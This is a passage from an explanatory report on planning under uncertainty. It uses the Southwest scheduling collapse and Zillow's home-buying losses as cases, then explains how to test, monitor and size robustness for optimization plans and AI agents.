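Southwest then invested $112.4 million in its operations control center, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025), which waived the last $11 million. Part of the money went into optimizers for getting aircraft and crews back on schedule.

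| Rank among the ten largest US airlines | 2022 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights on time | 6th | 3rd |
| Flights completed | 8th | 3rd |

The department attributes the improvement to the investments. That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it because the 2022 figures include the crisis itself. The 16,700 cancellations would have been 1.1 percent of Southwest's flights for the year even if it had flown its holiday peak of 4,000 flights every day. Earlier that quarter, before the storm, it had failed to complete only 0.9 percent of its flights. Its rank for completed flights would probably have risen in any later year without a similar collapse.

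Southwest's punctuality ranking also recovered before most of its planned improvements to winter operations were in place. The airline ranked third in January 2023 and, by its own account, second for the first three months of that year. A yearly ranking mostly reflects ordinary days, so a real test of the new recovery software would be another storm that closes two crew bases at once.

*Reliable Reserve-Crew Scheduling for Airlines* (2022) used computer tests to compare a method for planning reserve crews with traditional recovery models, using data from a medium-sized Dutch airline. The planning method led to fewer last-minute crew changes and fewer cancellations for lack of crew. The tests used the same data for both, so the difference in results comes from the planning method.

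The experiment covers a single day of operations and assumes that the need for reserves in one period is independent of the need in the next. The paper lists both as limitations. Neither condition held in Southwest's crisis, because each day's stranded crews created the next day's gaps. The Dutch result is therefore good evidence about routine disruptions, such as a few sick pilots or a late aircraft, but much weaker evidence about a collapse that builds over a week.

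### Zillow's offers for homes

Zillow's failure involved a forecasting model rather than a schedule. The company runs US property websites, and in 2018 it began to buy homes for cash, renovate them and resell them under the name Zillow Offers. Each purchase relied on a best guess of what the house would sell for some months later and a guess about how soon contractors could finish the work.

In 2021, Zillow misjudged both what its homes would sell for and how quickly it could renovate and resell them. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On November 2, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about 25 percent of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for, and it predicted another $240 million to $265 million in losses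 for the next quarter. Revenue from homes was about $260 million below the middle of the expected range, mainly because Zillow couldn't renovate and resell homes quickly enough.

A company that buys homes this way can overpay even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose every home is worth $400,000, the errors in the estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20,000, and the company offers $20,000 less than its estimate. Owners value a quick sale, so they accept any offer of at least $380,000. Offers reach that level only when the estimate is at least $400,000, so the company buys only homes it has not underestimated. It overestimates the value of these homes by about $16,000 on average, which leaves only $4,000 of its intended $20,000 margin.

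This is the optimizer's curse, except that the owners do part of the selecting. The problem gets worse if owners know about defects the algorithm can't detect, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour, because the owners of the worst houses are then the most eager to accept an offer.

The table adds two variations to the example. In one, managers raise every offer by $26,600 (7 percent of $380,000). In the other, the market weakens, and every estimate is $20,000 too high in addition to its random error.

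| Situation | Offers accepted | Average overestimate on homes bought | Average gain per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates right on average | 50% | $16,000 | $4,000 |
| Same estimates, offers raised by $26,600 | 91% | $3,600 | −$10,200 |
| All estimates $20,000 too high | 84% | $25,800 | −$5,800 |

Raising the offers reduces the selection problem, since owners accept nearly all of them, but the company loses money because it has decided to pay more. In both variations, the number of homes bought rises sharply, which a manager with a volume target could easily mistake for success.

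### What Zillow blamed and what its investors blamed

The 7 percent in the example comes from a lawsuit by Zillow's shareholders. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarized their allegations. The shareholders alleged that Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month and was falling behind its competitors. Under a program called Project Ketchup, they said, purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7 percent, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. They alleged that Zillow attributed the increase to better pricing models and strong demand when it spoke to investors. The complaint, which the law firm KTMC (2026) published, alleges that executives thought the model was pricing homes too low for the market at the time.

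The same program allegedly reduced the amount of work Zillow gave contractors and the rates it paid them. Many contractors then did less for Zillow or turned its jobs down, so unrenovated houses piled up. If so, Zillow's own decisions caused much of the capacity shortage that it had blamed on a tight supply of labor and materials.

Zillow said that prices had become too hard to predict. In a shareholder letter quoted by Fortune (2021), it argued that the business could be consistently profitable only at a large scale, where the uncertainty in its forecasts would tie up too much capital. In other words, the plan looked good at its nominal prices, but not once Zillow allowed for realistic errors. Stanford GSB reports that Seru, who had co-written a working paper on companies of this kind in December 2020, was not surprised by the closure.

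The size of the losses helps narrow down their causes. According to the court's summary, Zillow admitted overpaying for nearly 18,000 homes and expected to write off up to $569 million, or about $32,000 per home. It planned to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each, so the write-off would be about 8 percent of the average price.

Independent errors in individual estimates can't produce such a loss without some form of selection. If the errors had a standard deviation of $20,000 per home, the average error over 9,680 randomly chosen homes would have a standard deviation of only about $200. Something must have pushed the errors or the offers in the same direction on thousands of homes. Sellers accepting high offers more often than low ones would do that, as would a market that slowed after Zillow had bought, or a deliberate increase in the offers. The public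 figures don't show how much each contributed. The alleged increases went up to 7 percent, which suggests a lower average, and even 7 percent on every home would not quite account for the 8 percent loss.

The backlog made each of these problems more expensive. At the third quarter's pace of sales, Zillow would have needed more than six months just to sell the homes it had added to its stock in that quarter. Forecasts that only had to stay accurate through a short renovation now had to stay accurate for much longer, while Zillow paid to keep the houses.

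Zillow's accounts show a pre-tax loss of about $118 million on homes in the first half of 2021, before the third quarter's $422 million loss, so one bad forecast does not explain the whole loss.

No court has decided whether the shareholders are right. The district court ruled only that they could sue as a group. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld this in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2025), and Zillow (2026) was still asking the Supreme Court to review the decision in August 2026. Zillow argued on appeal, among other things, that it disclosed the manual increases only after the period covered by the lawsuit. Zillow seems to assume there that the increases happened, so the main dispute is over how much they mattered and what Zillow should have told investors.

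### No comparable record for AI agents

Neither case involved an AI agent that made the decisions itself. Southwest used conventional optimization software, and its schedulers ended up doing much of the work by hand. Zillow's valuation model did include a neural network, but human analysts contributed to the offers even before the alleged increases. No well-documented public record appears to link a failure to an AI agent following a nominal plan.

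That is only mildly reassuring, because companies rarely publish this kind of failure. Southwest's became public because it stranded two million people, and Zillow's because a listed company has to report large losses. Even then, Zillow didn't mention in its results announcement that it had raised the algorithm's offers. By its own account, it first disclosed this a week later. If an agent orders 5 percent too much stock all year, the company pays a slightly higher storage bill and there is no public inquiry. By contrast, vendors and their customers like to announce successes, usually without saying what the old system would have done in the same months.

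To attribute a loss to a nominal plan, an investigator would need a record of the numbers the agent used, their actual values, and a way to rerun the agent with the correct values. If the agent still makes the same bad decision, the loss has another cause. An agent whose answers vary from run to run would need to be rerun more than once. The public accounts of Southwest and Zillow don't contain the data for this test, although both companies presumably had much of it.

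## Tests that reveal a plan overfitted to its model

A company can rerun its own planning system with the correct numbers, which outsiders can't do for Southwest's or Zillow's plans, and it doesn't have to wait for a failure. Six tests cover most of the weaknesses described so far.

| Test | Inputs | Output | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb the parameters | Plan, model, range of error for each parameter | How often and how badly the plan breaks its constraints, and the value lost | A constraint missing from the model |
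| Compare slack with possible error | Plan, model, range of error for each parameter | List of constraints that could fail | Errors in prices and other parts of the objective |
| Replay past periods | Dated records, planning method | Cost in periods the planner had not seen | Events absent from the records |
| Re-solve with changed data | Planning method, slightly different data | How far the decisions move | A plan that is stable but wrong |
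| Apply a shared shock | Plan, list of common causes | Cost and violations under each shock | A common cause missing from the list |
| Repeat the same decision | AI agent, one fixed situation | Spread of the agent's answers | An agent that is consistently wrong |

### Perturbing the parameters and checking the slack

The perturbation test holds the plan fixed, draws new parameter values, and recalculates every constraint and the objective. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski applied it to the NETLIB problems, and Zhu and colleagues used a version of it to score language models.

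The tester can change one parameter or many. *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2026) does both, with changes of 1, 5 and 10 percent. Changing a single coefficient in the direction that hurts the nominal plan shows a manager what would happen if, for example, one cost rose. Changing many coefficients slightly simulates new data.

The test should record the size of each violation and the cost of repairing it, as well as the number of failures, because a plan with ten binding constraints can fail almost every time even if the errors are tiny. The simulation should make only the repairs that staff could make in time, such as trimming production to fit the available material. A simulation that instantly reassigned every stranded Southwest crew would have hidden the airline's main weakness.

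Hu suggests judging the results by the range of parameter values over which the plan stays feasible and its objective stays within a chosen distance ε of the best achievable value.

Checking the slack requires no random draws. For each constraint, the tester divides the slack by the largest total error that the uncertain coefficients could cause, Σ dⱼ|xⱼ|. A result below 1 means the constraint could fail. In the drug company's plan, the agent constraint has no slack, so it scores 0. The equipment constraint has 98 hours of slack. If equipment hours could be off by 10 percent, the largest possible error is 70 hours, and the constraint scores 1.4.

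Another test compares the size of a constraint's terms with the value the constraint requires. In constraint 372 of PILOT4, the absolute values of the terms add up to about 210,000, roughly 9,000 times the required 23.4, so the dangerous cancellation is visible before anyone perturbs a coefficient.

A tester can catch a constraint that an AI left out of the model by running the plan in a separately built simulator, which is less likely to omit the same constraint.

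### Replaying past periods in order

A replay simulates having used the planning method in the past. The tester picks a cutoff date, makes a plan using only the information available then, and scores it on the next period. The tester then moves the cutoff forward and repeats the process.

Splitting the periods at random can hide a trend, although it is easier than splitting them by time. Suppose demand starts at 100 units a week and rises by 2 units each week for 50 weeks. A planner who averages 40 randomly chosen weeks expects about 149 units, and the other ten weeks also average about 149, so the forecast looks accurate. A planner who averages the first 40 weeks expects 139 units, but the last ten weeks average 189, which reveals a shortfall of 50 units a week.

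The tester also has to hide corrections that arrived later. With a language model this may be impossible, because its training data may describe the test period. Removing the dates, as EnterpriseArena does, can help.

Replays work best when the plan doesn't affect what the records contain. A delivery company's decisions don't affect rainfall, but a record of one carrier's late deliveries doesn't show how another carrier would have done. If the company chose carriers at random, the tester can use inverse probability weighting, which Bastani and colleagues call the gold standard for randomized data. This method counts only the cases in which the new plan agrees with the recorded decision, and divides each result by the probability of that decision.

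With four equally likely carriers, about a quarter of the shipments are usable. But if a plan consists of ten such choices that have to be judged together, only about one record in a million matches it. The probabilities also have to be right. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation*, the method failed in 6.3 percent of test settings with the true probabilities and in 37 to 63 percent with estimated ones.

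Since every cutoff produces a different plan, a replay evaluates the planning method rather than the plan the company is about to use. In the same benchmark, choosing and evaluating policies on separate data reduced the bias by 58 to 92 percent, but this result also described the method. That may be enough for a company that replans every week, but a company about to build a warehouse needs to evaluate the specific plan it will use.

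### Measuring how far the decisions move

To test stability, the planner re-solves the problem with slightly different data and compares the decisions. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (2026) argues that managers need to know which decisions change, not only how much the optimal value changes. For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest measure is the number that flip. *Learning to reoptimize* (2026) limits this number, so that after a disruption the new production plan may change at most K of the machine set-ups scheduled for the near future.

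Another measure is the stability radius. According to *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026), a unique optimal decision usually stays the same if costs change by less than this radius. The radius is very small for the drug company's choice of supplier, because RawI becomes just as good if the price of RawII rises by ten cents, from $199.90 to $200.

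A large change in the decisions may be harmless, because two very different plans can cost almost the same. The tester should therefore also calculate how much more the old plan would cost than the new one under the new data. If the difference is small, the company can keep the old plan and avoid the disruption.

Planners who use scenarios should test their scenario-generation method for two kinds of stability by generating several sets of scenarios and solving the problem for each. The method has in-sample stability if the predicted costs are similar, and out-of-sample stability if the resulting plans have similar costs on a common, much larger set. gamma-opt's *Quality measures for scenario trees* notes that neither directly implies the other, and recommends adding scenarios or changing how they are generated if either is lacking. *Evaluation of scenario-generation methods for stochastic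 programming* (Kaut and Wallace, 2007) proposes minimum requirements for a method to meet before anyone relies on it.

A bad method can pass both checks. A newsvendor who always uses the single forecast of 100 units predicts the same cost and orders the same amount every time, but that order costs on average more than twice the minimum.

### Shared shocks and repeated decisions

A stress test measures how a plan performs when several parameters are wrong for the same reason. The tester lists possible shared causes, such as a storm, a closed port or a faulty forecasting model, and for each one changes all the affected parameters at once.

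The tester can also work backwards and find the smallest shock that breaks the plan. The depot with 100 trips reserved 182 spare minutes, so a delay of just over 1.8 minutes on every trip would break its plan. A manager can judge whether that delay is plausible more easily than whether a budget of uncertainty of 30.3 is adequate. An airline could similarly ask how many crew bases can close at once before schedulers fall behind. The test doesn't give the probability of any shock, so somebody still has to decide which ones are worth the cost of protecting against.

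An AI agent needs one more test because it may respond differently to the same situation. The tester presents that situation many times and records the spread of answers and the worst one. When decisions build on one another, the tester has to repeat the whole run, since small differences can grow into an agent bullwhip. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* found that repeated runs also exposed rule violations, with Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 breaking basic ordering rules in more than 25 percent of cases.

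Thirty runs give only a rough measure of the spread. If costs are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 20 percent below the measured value to 34 percent above it. To separate the agent's randomness from its response to conditions, the tester can run it several times under each of several demand histories and use the identity

total variance = average variance within a history + variance between the histories' averages.

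The first term is the agent's own variance. If it is large, a better forecast won't fix the problem. The company should also repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model.

### Estimating the optimality gap

A plan can perform worse than predicted and still be the best one available. *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999) shows how to estimate a plan's optimality gap, which is how much more it costs on average than the best possible plan. Let f(x, ξ) be the cost of plan x in scenario ξ, x̂ the plan under test, and z* the lowest expected cost of any plan.

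The tester first measures the plan's average cost on N fresh scenarios:

U = (1/N) Σ f(x̂, ξᵢ).

The tester then draws m new batches of n scenarios each, finds the best plan for each batch separately, and averages the optimal costs:

L = (1/m) Σₖ [lowest value over x of (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, ξₖᵢ)].

On average, U equals the true cost of x̂, and L is at most z* because of the bias in sample average approximation. The difference U − L is therefore, on average, at least as large as the true gap. With approximately 95 percent confidence, the gap is between zero and

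max(U − L, 0) + 2s_U/√N + 2s_L/√m,

where s_U is the standard deviation of the plan's cost across scenarios and s_L is that of the batches' optimal costs. (The exact multipliers come from the t-distribution and are close to 2 for large samples.)

In an invented example, a plan has a predicted cost of 100 but averages 112 on fresh scenarios, and the re-solved samples average 97. The estimated gap is 112 − 97 = 15. If the two error terms are 2 and 3, the gap is at most 20 with 95 percent confidence. This calculation doesn't use the predicted cost, which was 12 too low. That difference of 12 measures how much worse the plan did than predicted, not how much a better plan could save.

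A gap of 15 does not prove that a better plan exists either. Sampling error aside, the lowest achievable cost could be anywhere between 97 and 112. Mak and colleagues prove that, on average, L never falls as the batches get larger. If larger batches raise L to 108, the estimated gap shrinks to 4 without any change to the plan. If L stays near 97, a much better plan probably exists.

The estimate is more precise if the tester evaluates x̂ on the same batches used to find the optimal costs. Each batch then gives

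G = (1/n) Σ f(x̂, ξᵢ) − [lowest value over x of (1/n) Σ f(x, ξᵢ)],

which can't be negative. An unusually expensive batch raises both terms, so most of the luck cancels. Mak and colleagues tried both versions on four problems, with 30 batches each.

| Problem | 95% interval, separate scenarios | 95% interval, shared scenarios | Width of shared interval, relative to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning vehicles | 0 to 328 | 0 to 28 | 0.2% |
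| Expanding power capacity | 0 to 1,329 | 0 to 243 | 0.08% |
| Positioning a freight fleet | 0 to 2,616 | 0 to 187 | 0.07% |
| Expanding a telecom network | 0 to 1.09 | 0 to 0.77 | 8% |

Batches of 25 scenarios were enough for the freight fleet problem, although it has about a trillion possible ones. The telecom problem needed batches of 1,000 and took about 44 hours on the computers of the time. Bayraksan and Morton (2005), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, later justified a version of the test that requires solving one problem instead of about 30.

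The gap is only as reliable as the distribution that generates the scenarios. If demand has shifted but the scenarios still come from the old distribution, a plan can show almost no gap even though its real cost has risen sharply.

### Correcting the estimate without spare data

A trusted simulator can easily generate fresh scenarios for testing, but real records may be too scarce to set any aside. The usual compromise is cross-validation, which means leaving out part of the data, making a plan from the rest, scoring the plan on the omitted part, and repeating this for each part. The resulting estimate often understates how well the real plan will perform, because each of these plans uses less data.

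*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) shows how serious this can be. A planner chooses from 100 projects, of which 14 are worth +1 each and 86 are worth −1 each. The planner has three noisy measurements of each project and picks every project whose measurements average above zero.

| Estimate of the chosen projects' total value | Average result |
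|---|---|
| Same data used for choosing and evaluating | 18.36 |
| Cross-validation, leaving out one measurement | −1.86 |
| Corrected estimate | 2.95 |
| True value | 2.97 |

Cross-validation wrongly indicates that doing nothing would be better than following the plan. It accurately estimates the value of a plan based on two measurements per project, which is about −1.87, but the planner has three measurements for each.

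The correction by Gupta and colleagues adds a little random noise to each estimate and calculates how much the optimal value changes. The added noise makes the predicted value more optimistic because it gives the optimizer more errors in its favor to choose from. The method uses the rate of increase to estimate how much optimism the existing noise has already caused, then subtracts that amount.

The method requires a linear objective, constraints that are known exactly, and unbiased, roughly normal errors whose size is known. It also works best with many uncertain quantities, so that its own random errors average out. It therefore suits a company choosing among thousands of promotions better than it suits the drug company, whose uncertain agent content affects a constraint.

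Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive a correction for smooth problems. If the plan depends on fitted parameters θ, the corrected cost is

average cost in the data − (1/n²) Σ gᵢᵀIFᵢ.

Here gᵢ measures how the cost in observation i changes with θ, and IFᵢ/n approximates how much that observation changed θ during fitting. When an observation moves the plan in a direction that lowers the cost in that observation, the product is negative and the correction raises the estimate.

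Suppose the newsvendor picks the order quantity that would have cost the least over the past 52 weeks. Its average cost over those weeks is about 34.1, but its expected future cost is about 36.1. The correction adds the missing amount, about 2, without solving the problem again.

The criterion can also help choose between plans. Iyengar and colleagues used it to set a limit on portfolio weights, and it identified the best limit in 65 percent of 200 trials. Using uncorrected costs identified the best limit in 6 percent of trials. Ten-fold cross-validation did so in 63 percent but took about ten times as much computation as the criterion.

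The formula doesn't apply directly to linear programs, whose plans jump from corner to corner instead of changing smoothly. Iyengar and colleagues handle linear programs by adding a small smoothing term. The correction can also fail if small changes in the data make a constraint switch between binding and slack, or if the model has too many parameters for the available data, as large neural networks often do.

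An estimate corrected for bias can still be noisy. *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that common corrections can make an estimate so variable that a company can no longer tell whether the winning option is worth adopting. In large samples, the Optimizer's Information Criterion adds little variation, but it leaves the estimate about as noisy as the uncorrected average. These corrections also assume that the future resembles the data.

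### Monitoring after deployment

Each of these tests covers only conditions that someone chose or recorded. A person chooses the error ranges, the shocks and the scenario generator, and a replay contains only recorded events from the chosen years. A program that searches for the worst case can find combinations that people overlook, but only among the parameters it can change. Deployment adds conditions nobody listed, so the company has to keep checking the plan while it is in use.

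The basic test compares a plan's actual cost with its predicted cost, which requires saving each prediction when the plan is made. Suppose a weekly plan has a predicted cost of 100 but an actual cost that averages 112, with a standard deviation of 30 from week to week. A one-sided test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate needs about 54 weeks of data to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference.

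The company should save the nominal parameters too. If the real values were close to them but the cost was still too high, the model probably omits something or the staff didn't carry out the plan. If the real values were far from them, the problem is in the forecasts.

A drift alarm watches the forecast errors directly. One standard version, called CUSUM, keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − 0.5),

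where eₜ is the latest error in standard deviations. It sounds an alarm when S exceeds 5. With independent, normally distributed errors, a false alarm occurs about once in 930 periods. If the average error shifts by one standard deviation, the alarm takes about 10 periods, and if it shifts by half of one, about 38.

An alarm doesn't always justify a new plan. *Solve Smart, Not Often* (2025) uses a change detector to select the data that are still relevant, then decides whether to re-solve by weighing the extra cost of keeping an outdated plan against a fixed cost for each re-solve. If a changed constraint makes the old plan infeasible, the company may have to re-solve anyway.

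Rare failures take much longer to appear. If a plan has an independent 1 percent chance of failing in each period, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n periods is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For this to reach 95 percent,

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

so the company needs 299 periods. That is about ten months of daily plans, nearly six years of weekly plans or 25 years of monthly ones. Conversely, a weekly plan that has run for a year without failing could still have a failure rate of up to 5.6 percent, at the same level of confidence.

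Running the plan at 299 warehouses for one week provides as much evidence as running it at one warehouse for 299 weeks only if the warehouses' failures are independent. They are unlikely to be independent if the warehouses all face the same storm or use the same AI model. A simulator can produce 299 weeks of results in seconds, but only from the conditions built into it.

Recording near misses gives an earlier warning than counting failures. The depot can learn something every day by logging how many of its 182 spare minutes it uses. If daily usage climbs from 60 minutes to 150 over a month, the depot has reason to act even though it has not run out.

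## How much efficiency to give up for robustness

Spare capacity costs money even on days when nobody needs it. Bertsimas and Sim measured the trade-off on a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose from 200 items to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. The weights are uncertain, and the budget of uncertainty, Γ, limits how many weights can take their worst values at once.

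Full protection lowers the value of the load from 5,592 to 5,283, a loss of 5.5 percent. With Γ at 36.8, the loss is 1.5 percent, and the chance of an overload is at most 0.571 percent.

To choose a level, the planner also needs to know what an overload costs. The total to minimize is then

value lost + chance of an overload × cost of an overload.

With a Γ of 25.5, the expected loss is 61 + 0.0419 × 500 = 82 if an overload loses 500 in value. It rises to 61 + 0.0419 × 5,592 = 295 if an overload loses 5,592, the value of the whole unprotected load.

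| Γ | Value of load | Chance of overload, at most | Value lost | Total if an overload costs 500 | Total if an overload costs 5,592 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | 50% | 0 | 250 | 2,796 |
| 25.5 | 5,531 | 4.19% | 61 | **82** | 295 |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 0.571% | 86 | 89 | 118 |
| 48.1 | 5,481 | 0.0435% | 111 | 111 | **113** |
| Full protection | 5,283 | 0 | 309 | 309 | 309 |

The first row shows 50 percent because the errors are symmetric. Of these five levels, 25.5 is best at the lower overload cost and 48.1 at the higher one.

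The probabilities are upper bounds, so the totals exaggerate the risk. If the items have similar weights and the errors are spread evenly across their ranges, the chance of an overload at a Γ of 25.5 is below 0.1 percent, and the total for the expensive overload is about 66 instead of 295. A planner who relied on the bound would choose a Γ of 48.1 and lose about 45 more than necessary.

The bounds can also be too low, because they assume independent errors. If, 1 percent of the time, a faulty scale leaves all the items heavier than their labels, only full protection is sure to help. It becomes the best of the five levels once an overload costs more than about 19,000, compared with about 455,000 if errors are independent.

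### The marginal cost of protection

The planner can also calculate what each increase in protection costs per overload avoided.

| Increase in Γ | Extra value lost | Reduction in the chance of an overload | Cost per overload avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25.5 | 61 | 45.8 points | 133 |
| 25.5 to 36.8 | 25 | 3.62 points | 691 |
| 36.8 to 48.1 | 25 | 0.53 points | 4,739 |
| 48.1 to full protection | 198 | 0.04 points | 455,000 |

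An increase is worthwhile if its cost per overload avoided is less than the cost of an overload. The planner only needs a rough idea of that cost, since any figure between 4,739 and 455,000 leads to the same choice among these levels. If Γ can vary continuously, with L(Γ) the value lost and p(Γ) the chance of an overload, the planner should stop where

−L′(Γ) / p′(Γ) = cost of an overload.

The left side is the marginal cost of protection.

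Electricity planners in Great Britain use a version of this rule. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) reports that National Grid valued each megawatt-hour that customers needed but didn't receive at £17,000, and put the cost of a megawatt of extra generating capacity at £49,000 a year. One more megawatt therefore saves £17,000 for every hour of shortage, and pays for itself if the expected shortage is longer than 49,000 / 17,000 = 2.88 hours a year, which is close to the official reliability standard of three hours.

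Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, derive a similar formula for plans based on a forecast. They first measure how far past outcomes fell from their forecasts, on data not used to train the forecasting model. To cover 90 percent of outcomes, they make the uncertainty set just large enough to contain slightly over 90 percent of those past errors. The guarantee holds for any forecasting model, but only if the new case comes from the same process as the old ones. For convex problems where only the objective is uncertain, and under some further technical conditions,

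marginal cost of reliability = κ / f.

Here κ is how much the worst-case cost rises when the set grows by one unit, and f is the density of forecast errors at the edge of the set. Extra reliability raises the worst-case cost more when the plan is sensitive to errors (a large κ). It also does so when errors at the edge of the set are rare (a small f), because the set then has to grow a lot to cover slightly more cases. Suppose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 20 and κ is 1. Raising reliability by a tenth of a percentage point then adds about 0.1 to the worst-case cost at 90 percent reliability and about 0.7 at 99 percent.

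### Average cost, tail cost and regret

The knapsack totals are averages, which suit a company that packs thousands of loads and can absorb an occasional overload. A company that might not survive one could minimize the tail cost instead. For the average over the worst 5 percent of outcomes, the total becomes

value lost + (chance of an overload / 0.05) × cost of an overload,

provided that the chance is at most 5 percent. With an overload cost of 500, this gives 480 at a Γ of 25.5, 143 at 36.8 and 115 at 48.1, so the company should now choose 48.1. The calculation is the same as for average cost with an overload 20 times as expensive.

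Both rules need probabilities. Minimax regret doesn't, which makes it popular for decisions such as how many power stations a country will need. The planner lists scenarios and defines the regret of plan x in scenario i as

Rᵢ(x) = cost of x in scenario i − lowest cost of any plan in scenario i,

then picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Subtracting the lowest cost keeps a scenario that is equally bad for every plan from dominating the choice.

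In the newsvendor problem, suppose each missing unit costs 9 and each leftover unit costs 1. If the planner considers demands from 60 to 140, an order of 132 has a regret of 72 at both extremes, and any other order has a higher regret at one of them. If the planner raises the highest demand to 160, the order with the lowest maximum regret rises to 150. Adding scenarios between the extremes does not change this order.

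Zachary proves that two scenarios always determine the result when there is one quantity to choose and the costs are convex. For the winter of 2019–20, National Grid considered 19 scenarios, and two minor variants, one with low demand and one with a cold winter, determined the answer of 47.8 gigawatts. The choice of rule hardly mattered in this case, because minimizing average cost gave between 47.7 and 48.1 gigawatts, depending on which scenarios Zachary included, all weighted equally. The 0.4 gigawatts between those two figures would cost about £20 million a year, less than 1 percent of the cost of the whole capacity.

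Minimax regret has a stranger weakness when several firms propose projects. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives an example with three projects whose costs are additive, with negative costs representing profits.

| Scenario | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −2 |

When X, Y and Z are all offered, a planner using minimax regret selects only Y, with a largest regret of 2. If nobody offers Z, the planner selects X and Y, with a largest regret of 1. Offering Z makes a better result possible in scenario C, which raises the regret of choosing X and Y, so the planner drops X even though it doesn't select Z. A rival of the firm behind X could submit Z to get X excluded.

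### Choosing the size of the set from data

A planner can also choose the level of protection by cross-validation, trying several sizes of uncertainty set and keeping the one whose plans have the lowest average cost on held-out data.

Using held-out cases to choose the level of protection works poorly if the protection is meant to prevent rare failures. Suppose the real chance of an overload at a Γ of 36.8 is 0.571 percent and the planner has 200 held-out cases. There is about a 32 percent chance that none of them contains an overload. If none does, a Γ of 36.8 will look better than a Γ of 48.1 by 25, however serious an overload would have been.

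*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses the radius by testing the guarantee instead of the average cost. For each candidate radius, it computes the robust plan and the worst average cost that the model predicts for that plan. It then picks a radius for which the plan's actual average cost stays at or below that prediction in a target share of batches of held-out data. If no candidate reaches the target, it keeps doubling the largest radius. A manager still has to choose the target, and choosing 95 percent rather than 99 is a judgment about how serious a failure would be.

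### Robust satisficing

In robust satisficing, a manager specifies the largest acceptable loss rather than how much error to protect against. The planner then looks for the plan that can tolerate the most error without exceeding that loss.

For example, a manager willing to give up 2 percent of the unprotected load's value would set the target at 5,480. The highest level in the knapsack table that meets this target is 48.1. A manager willing to give up only 1.5 percent would be limited to 25.5, where the bound on the chance of an overload is nearly 100 times higher. It therefore makes sense to calculate the whole trade-off before setting the target.

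The best-known model, by Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, works somewhat differently. It doesn't look for the largest error that leaves the target intact. As Sim, Tang and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, it minimizes κ subject to

target − expected reward under P ≤ κ × (distance from P to the data)

for every probability distribution P. The result can miss the target, but the shortfall grows no faster than κ times the distance. Long and colleagues call κ the plan's fragility.

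The two versions can lead to quite different decisions. Suppose the newsvendor's forecast is 100 units, demand can be anywhere from 0 to 180, and a cost of 36 is acceptable. Ordering 116 units keeps the cost within 36 over the widest range around the forecast, from 80 to 120. To minimize fragility, applying the same formula to demand itself, the seller should order 136 units. The cost then exceeds 36 by at most 4.5 for each unit of forecast error.

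| Demand | Cost of ordering 116 | Cost of ordering 136 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 36 | 56 |
| 100 | 16 | 36 |
| 120 | 36 | 16 |
| 180 | 576 | 396 |

The first order suits a seller who trusts the forecast to within 20 units, and the second suits one who worries about much larger errors. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) connects the versions by making the permitted shortfall grow as a power of the error. A higher power brings the result closer to the first version.

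The target can also come from data. Sim and colleagues suggest a target of Ẑ − χσ/√S, where Ẑ is a plan's average reward over S past records, σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, and the manager chooses χ. For a plan that averaged $100,000 a week over 100 weeks, with a standard deviation of $20,000, a χ of 1 gives a target of $98,000.

Long and colleagues found that their method improved results on new data in tests on portfolios and on stock shared between locations. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) compares two ways of using a fixed budget for protection. Maximizing the radius of the set of distributions protected slightly better on new data than minimizing the worst-case chance of violating a constraint.

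These results are useful, but they don't show that satisficing avoids optimization. *The satisficing vs optimizing debate* points out that any satisficing problem can be rewritten as an optimization problem with the same solutions, so the question is what to optimize and what merely to satisfy. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of their formula for marginal cost, every target strictly between the easiest and hardest achievable ones corresponds to a set size for which the satisficing plan is also an optimal robust plan. A manager who sets such a target is therefore also choosing a set size, though a loss of 2 percent is probably easier to discuss than a Γ of 48.1.

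### Are worst-case plans wasteful?

A common objection to robust plans is that they waste resources on events that almost never happen, and they can. In a knapsack test by Zhao and colleagues, a robust planner that ignored the available forecasts and protected against all past variation in the items' values chose no items at any reliability level from 60 to 95 percent, so its plan was safe but had no value.

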